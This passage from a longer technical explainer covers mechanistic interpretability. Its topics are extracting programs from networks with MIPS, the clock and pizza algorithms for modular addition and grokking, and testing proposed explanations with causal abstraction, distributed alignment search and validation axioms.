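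For example, if the vectors are (3, 1), (2, 5) and (0, 1), then (0, 1) spans an area of 3 with (3, 1) and an area of 2 with (2, 5), and the remaining pair spans an area of 13. The GCD of these areas is 1, so the smallest cell has area 1. To find such a cell, MIPS runs Euclid's algorithm on two of the areas, here 3 and 2, and applies the same steps to the vectors. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 1 with a remainder of 1, so MIPS subtracts (2, 5) once from (3, 1). The result is (1, −4), which spans an area of 1 with (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) four times shortens it to (1, 0), and the basis is now (1, 0) and (0, 1).

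But even perfect data would not make this basis unique. The vectors (3, 5) and (4, 7) also span an area of 1, and they generate exactly the same points:

7 × (3, 5) − 5 × (4, 7) = (1, 0)

3 × (4, 7) − 4 × (3, 5) = (0, 1)

The integer matrix that links the two bases has determinant 1, so the choice between them is the freedom in integer coordinates described earlier. Michaud and colleagues accept any basis that gives integer labels and the right cell volume, then shorten its vectors as far as they can.

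Short vectors may not correspond to meaningful variables, because their length depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. In the mixed network, raising the current number by 1 moves the state by (1, 1), and raising the previous number by 1 moves it by (2, 1). Subtracting the shorter vector from the longer one gives (1, 0), and subtracting that from (1, 1) gives (0, 1). So the shortest basis is u and v, and MIPS would return the messy program. Its outputs would be correct and its variables would be integers, but no variable would be the previous number.

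A program that Michaud and colleagues extracted for this task shows the ambiguity in practice:

new a = −b + x + 99

new b = −x + 99

y = new a

Here b is 99 minus the current number, and a is the sum. Apart from a sign and an offset, this is the alternative basis from the previous section.

When the update is linear, MIPS can read lattice vectors straight from the weights. Leaving out constants, the hidden state after t steps is

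hₜ = Vxₜ + WVxₜ₋₁ + W²Vxₜ₋₂ + …

If the inputs are integers, every state is an integer combination of V, WV, W²V and so on. For the mixed network, V = (1, 1), WV = (2, 1) and W²V = 0, so this method finds the current and previous numbers without looking at any hidden states. It uses the network's update rule, which cannot be determined from the positions of the hidden states alone.

### From tables to Python

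Once each hidden state has a label, MIPS can write f and g as lookup tables and search for short formulas that reproduce them. A Boolean table always has at least one formula, which lists every combination of inputs that gives 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, MIPS also tries a formula based on how many of them are 1, and keeps the shorter of the two. This is how it found the formula "b+c+d>1" for the adder's carry.

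For integers, MIPS first tries linear regression and rounds the coefficients. If the function isn't linear, it searches all valid formulas of up to six symbols, built from variables, constants and operations such as addition, absolute value and remainder. It accepts the first formula that matches 100 data points. If no formula matches, it inserts a placeholder, and the program fails. MIPS then puts the formulas into a loop over the input sequence.

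Normalisers reduce the formulas extracted for the sum of the last five numbers from 16 variable terms and six constants to ten variable terms and no constants. Michaud and colleagues credit the Jordan form with simplifying the recurrent part. The Toeplitz and de-biasing steps together reduced how often x appears and how many terms the output needs, and snapping made it possible to represent every variable as an integer.

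The messy program is correct too. Its variables keep their starting values while the input is zero, so the large constants only compensate for an arbitrary offset.

### Which tasks MIPS solved

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. It solved 32. The success rate varied widely with the kind of formula search that a task called for:

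| Formula search | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 |
| Search over integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

MIPS is close to reliable on linear tasks with integers but fails on most of the nonlinear ones. For example, it solved cumulative addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8. The formula is equally short in each case, so the difficulty is probably in finding integers in the hidden state, which has one number in the modulo 3 network and 67 in the modulo 8 network.

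The team excluded tasks on which training failed to reach 100% accuracy, so the score of 32 out of 62 is how often extraction works on networks that already pass their test. Extraction counts as a success if the program solves the task, which doesn't establish that the network uses the same steps.

The team also gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, which solved 30. Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. The conditions were very different, since GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts after seeing an example with lists of ten items, while the networks trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues made the comparison to see whether MIPS could solve tasks that a language model could not, and it provides little evidence about today's much stronger models.

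The MIPS paper identifies two main reasons for failure. One is noise or nonlinearity that distorts the lattice. On the task |current| − |previous|, for example, a few entries in the lookup table had the wrong integer. A person could still recognise the formula, but MIPS rejected it because it didn't match every data point. The paper suggests training on a smaller range of numbers and notes that many of the failures were near misses.

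Some networks also compute with continuous variables, which is why MIPS failed on the majority tasks, where the network must output the most frequent number so far. Suppose a network stored the share of ones among the digits it had read. After up to ten digits, this could be any fraction with a denominator from 1 to 10. These are all multiples of 1/2,520, so a lattice exists, but integer labels based on it would hide the simple quantity the network was tracking.

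### Building discreteness in

In the later *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this conversion after training by designing a transformer whose hidden state is a list of separate numbers. Each module appends its result to the list instead of mixing it into the existing numbers. It also learns which numbers to read, through a soft choice that narrows to a single selection during training. Each variable keeps its own place in the list, so nobody has to search for a basis afterwards.

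Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to MIPS on the discrete tasks where both were tested, and their method can also handle continuous variables. It still relies on thresholds, for example to decide when an attention pattern counts as a fixed offset and which output weights are small enough to drop. It also works only on networks built for the purpose, so it can't be used to find out what an ordinary transformer has learned. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) addresses that problem by extracting programs from transformers trained on individual synthetic tasks.

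## How was the basis for modular addition found, and is it unique?

MIPS looks for bits and integers, but transformers that learn modular addition use positions on circles as variables. The task has become a standard test case in interpretability, yet researchers still disagree about how many algorithms networks learn for it.

### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, as on a clock, where p is 12. We can place the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal distances around a circle, so that a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2π/p. We can then add two numbers by adding their angles, since a full turn doesn't change the position. The steps can also be larger. With w = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is called the frequency, counting from 0 to p goes around the circle k times.

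A network can store the angle of a as its cosine and sine. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine for the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity turns these into a score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a single layer of weights can do this last step. If p is prime, the score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

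For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with w = 72°, the number 3 is at 216° (cosine −0.809, sine −0.588) and 4 is at 288° (cosine 0.309, sine −0.951). The identities give a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the sum, which is the point for 2, at 144°. The scores for c = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.809, 0.309, 1, 0.309 and −0.809, so the answer is 2.

### Finding the waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network represents each input number by an embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads and 512 ReLU units then produce a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest.

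Activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed, which first suggested using a Fourier transform. Each of the 128 coordinates of the embedding has 113 values, one for each input number, and the transform rewrites these values as a sum of waves with frequencies from 1 to 56. An arbitrary list of values would need all 56 frequencies. Only six were noticeably large in the embedding, and the rest of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The useful variables were therefore ten cosines and sines, each with its own direction in the hidden state.

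The same waves also appeared at the network's output. The matrix that maps the ReLU units to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, and the remainder had less than 0.55% of its norm. Along these directions, the units' activations closely followed cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

The identities require products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and Nanda and colleagues traced some of these to attention. In two of the four heads, the share of attention given to each input varies as a wave. These heads form the products by multiplying that share by values that also vary as waves.

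### Which parts of the basis are arbitrary

Four more networks that differed only in their random seed used three or four frequencies each, and every network had a different set. The task favours no frequency. Multiplying every number by the same non-zero d modulo a prime preserves addition, because da + db = d(a + b), but turns one frequency into another. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) accordingly predicts a circular embedding but not its frequency.

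The axes within each circle are also arbitrary. A network can shift all its input angles by φ, as long as it shifts the output angles by 2φ. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found this relation in a simpler network with one hidden layer, trained modulo 23. The input phases varied widely across units, and each output phase was twice the input phase. They also explain how a unit acquires its frequency. Its random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out large, with input and output phases already close to this relation, grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit.

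Circles also appear outside transformers and in other tasks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in recurrent networks, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the approach to other groups, though later work on permutations disputes that extension.

### Removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the network's computation and measuring the loss on the test pairs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, so uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

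| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the ReLU units' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. So the network depends on the waves found with the Fourier transform, and the rest of its logits makes its predictions slightly worse.

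The team then replaced the logits with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. This formula explained 95% of the logits' variance, and its loss was 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is lower than the network's. Judging the network by the formula is therefore risky.

In this case, the network's own loss settles whether its answers are right. If a wrong answer has the highest logit, the right one has a probability of at most ½ and a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. A single mistake among the roughly 8,940 test pairs would raise the average loss to at least 0.00008, more than 300 times the measured value. So the network got every test pair right. It had also reached 100% on the training pairs, which means that it computes the rule on its whole domain. (Proofs that reason from the weights instead of running every input come later.)

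### Why the network generalises so suddenly

The network fitted its training pairs early, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late, sudden generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two measures, which they applied throughout training to look for progress that the accuracy did not show. Restricted loss is the loss when only waves at the final five frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those waves are removed.

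Until about epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising its examples without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was relying increasingly on the five frequencies, even though its training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped sharply only after that, up to about epoch 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised.

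The jump in accuracy therefore came after the general method had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, because the waves can solve the task with smaller weights than memorisation. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, so there was no delay.

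These measures can be computed only after training, because they require the final frequencies, and the team could not predict when the jump would happen.

He and colleagues also found memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, but in their network the waves were already growing during memorisation. Each unit initially contained a mixture of frequencies, which weight decay later pruned to one. The size of the weights kept increasing in the first stage of generalisation, whereas in the transformer it fell while the circuit formed. The experiments used different networks and amounts of weight decay, and trained on different shares of the data (75% and 30%), so grokking may not always follow the same sequence.

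### How several frequencies make the answer safer

The network computes approximate scores for 113 candidate answers rather than an exact value of a + b, and it is right as long as the correct candidate scores highest. Its answer stays the same if every score is off by less than half the gap between the highest score and the next highest.

With one frequency and p = 5, the gap is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. With p = 113, it is only 1 − cos(2π/113), or 0.0015, whichever frequency the network uses. At frequency 14, for instance, the highest-scoring wrong answer is 8 away from the right one. It scores 0.998 because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn of 113.

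Nanda and colleagues explain why a second frequency helps. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves eliminates it. A candidate 16 away still scores 0.994 and 0.962 on these two frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it −0.651. The next table shows the gaps that result from adding the network's frequencies with equal weights:

| Frequencies | Right answer | Best wrong answer | Gap |
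|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 2.466 | 0.534 |
| 14, 35, 41, 52 | 4 | 2.900 | 1.100 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 2.590 | 2.410 |
| All 56 | 56 | −0.5 | 56.5 |

With five frequencies, the network can tolerate an error of 1.2 in every score, compared with less than 0.001 for one frequency. To get the same gap from a single wave, it would have to make that wave about 1,560 times as large. (The trained network weights its frequencies unequally, so its actual gaps differ from these.)

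*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable gap grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, the theorem guarantees that four random frequencies leave a gap of more than 0.4 with a probability of at least one half. In the paper's experiments, the number of learned frequencies also grew logarithmically, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding, which used every frequency. Adding an embedding or a layer to these networks made the number of frequencies grow logarithmically, but McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

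### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and again found circular embeddings. They call the method described so far the clock, but they also found a different one, the pizza, in networks whose attention always gives the two inputs equal weight.

The pizza method starts by averaging the two points on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

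½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The average lies on a line through the centre, and the sum a + b determines the direction of that line. Its position along the line depends on the difference a − b. Modulo 5, the pairs (1, 1), (0, 2) and (3, 4) all sum to 2, and their averages lie on the line at 72°, at distances of 1, 0.309 and −0.809 from the centre. The minus sign means the last one is on the opposite side of the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

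To read off the sum, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the average is on, and it has to double the angle. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t (the error is at most 0.17). The resulting score is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock's score has no such factor. The clock also has to multiply values from the two inputs, whereas the pizza only adds them and takes absolute values. ReLU units can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). After training a network that also adds the two inputs before its nonlinear step, He and colleagues replaced its ReLU with the absolute value or the square, and the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, which change sign when x does, accuracy dropped to about 4%, no better than guessing.

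The pizza algorithm is weakest on pairs that lie almost opposite each other on the circle. For (0, 2) modulo 5, the extra factor reduces the gap from 0.691 to 0.214. Modulo 59, the worst pairs keep only 2.7% of the gap. Different pairs are almost opposite on a circle with another frequency, so using several frequencies helps here too.

They don't remove the weakness altogether. In the idealised network that He and colleagues analyse, with squares in place of ReLU, the extra factor is squared, and the score expands to

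½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c))

The last two terms create false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 10 modulo 23, the correct answer is 13, and the false peaks are at 6 and 20. Adding up all 11 frequencies sharpens the false peaks along with the true one, and leaves the gap between the correct answer and the next highest half as large as it would be without the false peaks.

### Telling the two apart

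Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in two ways. One measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. If the network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, the responses are identical and the measure is 1. In the clock, the response to one input depends on the other, so the two responses generally differ.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, is the variation in the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts.

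| | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with one circle left | 32.8% | not given |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a decent fit.

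Both networks have the same kind of embedding and get every answer right, so neither the basis nor the outputs show which algorithm a network uses. In networks trained with a mix of ordinary and constant attention, the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share before they switched.

Circles do not always appear, either. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and the paper does not explain their algorithms.

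### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number below 91 from its remainders on division by 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, so each unit instead responds to a band of neighbouring positions on its circle. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so bands from several frequencies have few numbers in common.

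Replacing the units of many trained networks with fitted waves often kept accuracy at 100%, which supports the abstract algorithm. Networks trained with the composite modulus 66 also tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the bands can be exact. But the algorithm deliberately does not specify how a network computes its waves, so it can cover both clock and pizza without showing that they take the same steps.

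Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer use the same circuit. They examined the inputs to the ReLU units, grouped by frequency. In both kinds, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the averages in the pizza algorithm do. This was true even of Zhong and colleagues' own clock network. A network that receives the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, used four dimensions, in which the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a two-dimensional projection of that torus. From hundreds of trained networks, the team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

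Their own measurements leave room for doubt. When they recalculated gradient symmetricity for all combinations of inputs and outputs, the distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 for the two most different designs. They label the 0.78 difference "very strong". They also report that a few units in the ordinary transformers receive a wave in a + b directly, which requires the multiplication that defines the clock. The attention layer in these networks seems to do a small part of the clock's computation before the ReLU units do the rest, so a program that described every step would need both parts.

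## How can a claimed basis be tested?

Coordinates and outputs alone weren't enough to distinguish a clock network from a pizza network, so researchers also test a proposed program by changing values inside the network. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, defines when a simple program correctly describes a more complicated system.

### Swapping a carry

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source, records the value of one variable, and inserts that value while the network processes the base. Making the same swap in the program gives the output to expect from the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this experiment.

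For the binary adder, let the base be 3 + 4, the source 3 + 1, and the variable the carry after the first digit. In the base, the rightmost digits are 1 and 0, which gives a sum bit of 1 and a carry of 0. In the source, they are 1 and 1, which gives a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1. With the source's carry inserted, the program keeps its sum bit of 1 but carries an extra 1 into the second column, so it outputs 9 instead of 7. This prediction is specific because 9 is neither the base's answer nor the source's (4). Copying the whole hidden state would also change the sum bit and give 8.

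To run the experiment on a network, someone has to say where the carry is. Suppose the network stores the pair (s + c, s − c), the encoding from the first section, so that the base state is (1, 1) and the source state is (1, −1):

| Copied from the source | New state | Sum bit and carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 7 |
| Second number | (1, −1) | 0, 1 | 8 |
| Half the difference between them | (2, 0) | 1, 1 | 9 |

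Only the last swap matches the program. An experimenter who tried the two numbers one at a time would conclude that the network has no carry. Geiger and colleagues make the same point with a network for logical AND, whose two hidden numbers are its inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network gives the right output for every input, but swaps fail until the experimenter reverses the rotation.

The general definition needs an alignment, which assigns each program variable to a part of the network and supplies a function τ that translates the network's values into the program's. Write N(x; I) for the network's state on input x after an intervention I, and P for the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if

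τ(N(x; I)) = P(τ(x); τ(I))

for every input and every intervention. In words, intervening in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening in the program.

Researchers usually measure how close a network comes to this ideal. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. The ten-digit adder has about 1.1 trillion pairs of base and source at each step, so we normally test only a sample of the swaps, even when we can check every output.

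### Learning the rotation

Trying out directions by hand is impractical when the hidden state has hundreds of dimensions. Geiger and colleagues automated the search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation R of the hidden state. A swap then takes three steps: rotate the base state h_b and the source state h_s, replace some coordinates of the first with those of the second, and rotate back. As a formula,

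h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m)Rh_b + mRh_s]

where m is 1 for the coordinates assigned to the variable and 0 for the rest. The algorithm compares the network's answer after the swap with the program's answer and adjusts R by gradient descent to make them agree. The network's weights never change. For the adder above, a turn of 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to the sum bit and another proportional to the carry.

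The experimenter still chooses the program, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns the number of coordinates. Coordinates that belong to no variable form a remainder. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that this remainder should hold only activity that has no effect on the behaviour.

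Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. In a network with 16 units per layer, DAS found a rotation of the first layer that gave 100% accuracy for a program that computes the two equalities separately. The best match between variables and groups of individual units reached 73%, where guessing gives 50%. A rival program, which copies the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step, scored about 50% at the same layer. It solves the task just as well, so the swaps distinguished between two programs that no output test could separate. (These scores are somewhat flattering, because they come from the training pairs and from the best of three runs.)

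In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS found a perfect alignment with a variable for the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But a second rotation split that variable almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The model had stored the two words separately, and the relation could be worked out from them later. An attempt to split the equality variable in the smaller network the same way failed, scoring only 51%.

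DAS is a form of training, so it might create the behaviour it is meant to detect. As a control, Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks with random weights. It failed on small ones, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score in a very wide layer therefore means little unless it is compared with the score for an untrained network of the same size.

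### A swap that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe another way in which DAS can mislead. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃

The value x reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ also holds x, but the output does not depend on it. The unit h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0.

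If a source has x = 5 and a base has x = 1, swapping only the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the base state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had swapped x. The difference between the inputs came from h₁, but the swap affected the output through h₂ and left h₃ unchanged. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a dormant pathway and the apparent success an interpretability illusion.

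They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences in which Mary and John go somewhere and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first, both among the 3,072 nonlinear units of layer 8 and in the residual stream at the same layer. In the next table, a fall of 100% means that after the swap the model scores the two names equally on average, and a larger fall means that it scores the wrong name higher.

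| Swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the layer's units | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the whole layer has little effect, but replacing one direction within it has a large effect, which is what a dormant pathway would produce. At least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions don't affect its output, so there can be many directions like h₁. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and earlier work on this task had already located the signal there.

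In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test can reject a correct direction. In the toy network, even h₃ has a part that doesn't affect the output, because moving along (0, −1, 2) changes the output by −2 + 2 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, 20% of the intended change.

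However, that figure depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define the swap for vectors of length 1, and at that length the same vector turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling would make the loss larger, but there is no loss in this calculation. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same vector apart from its length. This network's output depends on a single direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases here. GPT-2's layer has 768 outputs, so it doesn't have this problem.

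Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The direction in the units flipped at most 4.2% of the answers, whereas their own studies often reach about 85%, so they would report that DAS had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the shift in preference because several parts of a model often share one signal. Three parts that each shifted the preference by about half would together change the answer.

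The rest of the dispute is about the choice of basis. The toy network's hidden layer is linear, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating it makes the misleading direction take over the role of h₃. Wu and colleagues conclude that such directions are facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. In a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix the values of separate components, such as a layer's units and the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues don't consider that a natural description. The first row of the table is the most useful for learning what the network does on ordinary inputs. If layer 8 passed on the order of the names, replacing the whole layer should change the answer, but it doesn't.

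### When the map does the work

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every program that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

1. The inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
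2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Assumptions 2 and 3 do most of the work. Since each input has its own hidden state, a flexible map can identify the input, work out the program's variable, and put the value in a coordinate of its own. After a swap, the inverse map can choose a hidden state that leads to the answer the program predicts. The map then carries out the program, and the network only has to be able to produce every answer. (The theorem covers swaps that insert values which other inputs can produce, as interchange interventions do.)

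An adder whose hidden states fell on exactly four points would violate assumption 2, because all inputs with the same sum bit and carry would share a point and no map could tell them apart from their hidden states. In a trained adder, the states only form tight clusters, and the tiny differences within a cluster may still identify the input. A map that had to treat each cluster as a single state couldn't use those differences.

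Sutter and colleagues also showed that ordinary training can find such maps. On the equality task, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, but nonlinear maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer and exceeded 80% even on randomly initialised networks. The team then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with Mary and John. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, yet the team found perfect alignments for untrained models of every size. The scores came from held-out examples, so testing the map on new inputs wasn't enough to expose the problem.

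Restricting the map to rotations makes the outcome depend on the network again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only once training was complete. An eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start, although the model didn't begin to learn the task until about step 3,000.

Networks may store some variables nonlinearly, and a test restricted to rotations would miss them. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. The same problem arose with the probes used on Othello-GPT, where a nonlinear classifier could compute the colour of a disc from other information. Researchers have tried remedies such as reporting a probe's accuracy together with its complexity, or measuring how easily it memorises arbitrary labels, but none has become standard.

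### Counting the explanations

Several explanations can pass even with strict limits on the map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) counted them in networks small enough that every candidate could be listed. One task was XOR, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1.

Researchers normally use two strategies, and one study tried both. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then interprets the circuit's units. For a network that computed XOR, this strategy found 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. The second strategy starts with a program and looks for places in the network that match the program's variables. It produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

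XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can fit all the data unusually easily. But the number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not single out one explanation. They suggest this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict and control the network. Anyone who believes there is one true explanation needs stricter criteria.

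Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid part of the problem by asking only whether two networks work in the same way. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries, and made 100 transformers from each. Their similarity measure, which compares hidden states across many variants of each network, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The measure can group networks whose algorithms are unknown, but it doesn't identify those algorithms.

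### Checking every step

Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that also compare the steps. They divide the network and the program into the same number of parts. For each part, a function α translates the network's state into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into a state. The axioms then require the following:

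- **Prefix equivalence:** after any number of parts, the translated network state equals the program's state.
- **Component equivalence:** starting from the network's own translated state, each part of the program produces the right next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program runs the first few parts and the network finishes, the final answer stays the same.
- **Component replaceability:** the answer also stays the same if the program replaces just one part.

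Each condition may fail on a share ε of the inputs. The prefix versions matter because errors can add up across steps. If each step of an adder is wrong on up to 1% of inputs, ten steps together could be wrong on up to 10%. A hundred steps could be wrong on every input, so the component results would not guarantee that the adder is ever right.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. The problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments. The network was right on 99.76% of the test problems. In the team's interpretation, the network's first layer reads the clauses, 34 units in the second layer each respond to certain assignments, and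 the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

The team described the 34 units in two ways. In the simple version, a unit switches on if the formula is true under any assignment on the unit's list. The other version uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a unit less active. The table gives the 95% upper bounds on the error rates for component equivalence and component replaceability:

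| Part of the program | Wrong internal state | Changed final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Trying assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Trying assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Combining the results | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The prefix error rates are the same except in the last row, where they are 1.3% with decision trees and 0.3% with simple lists.

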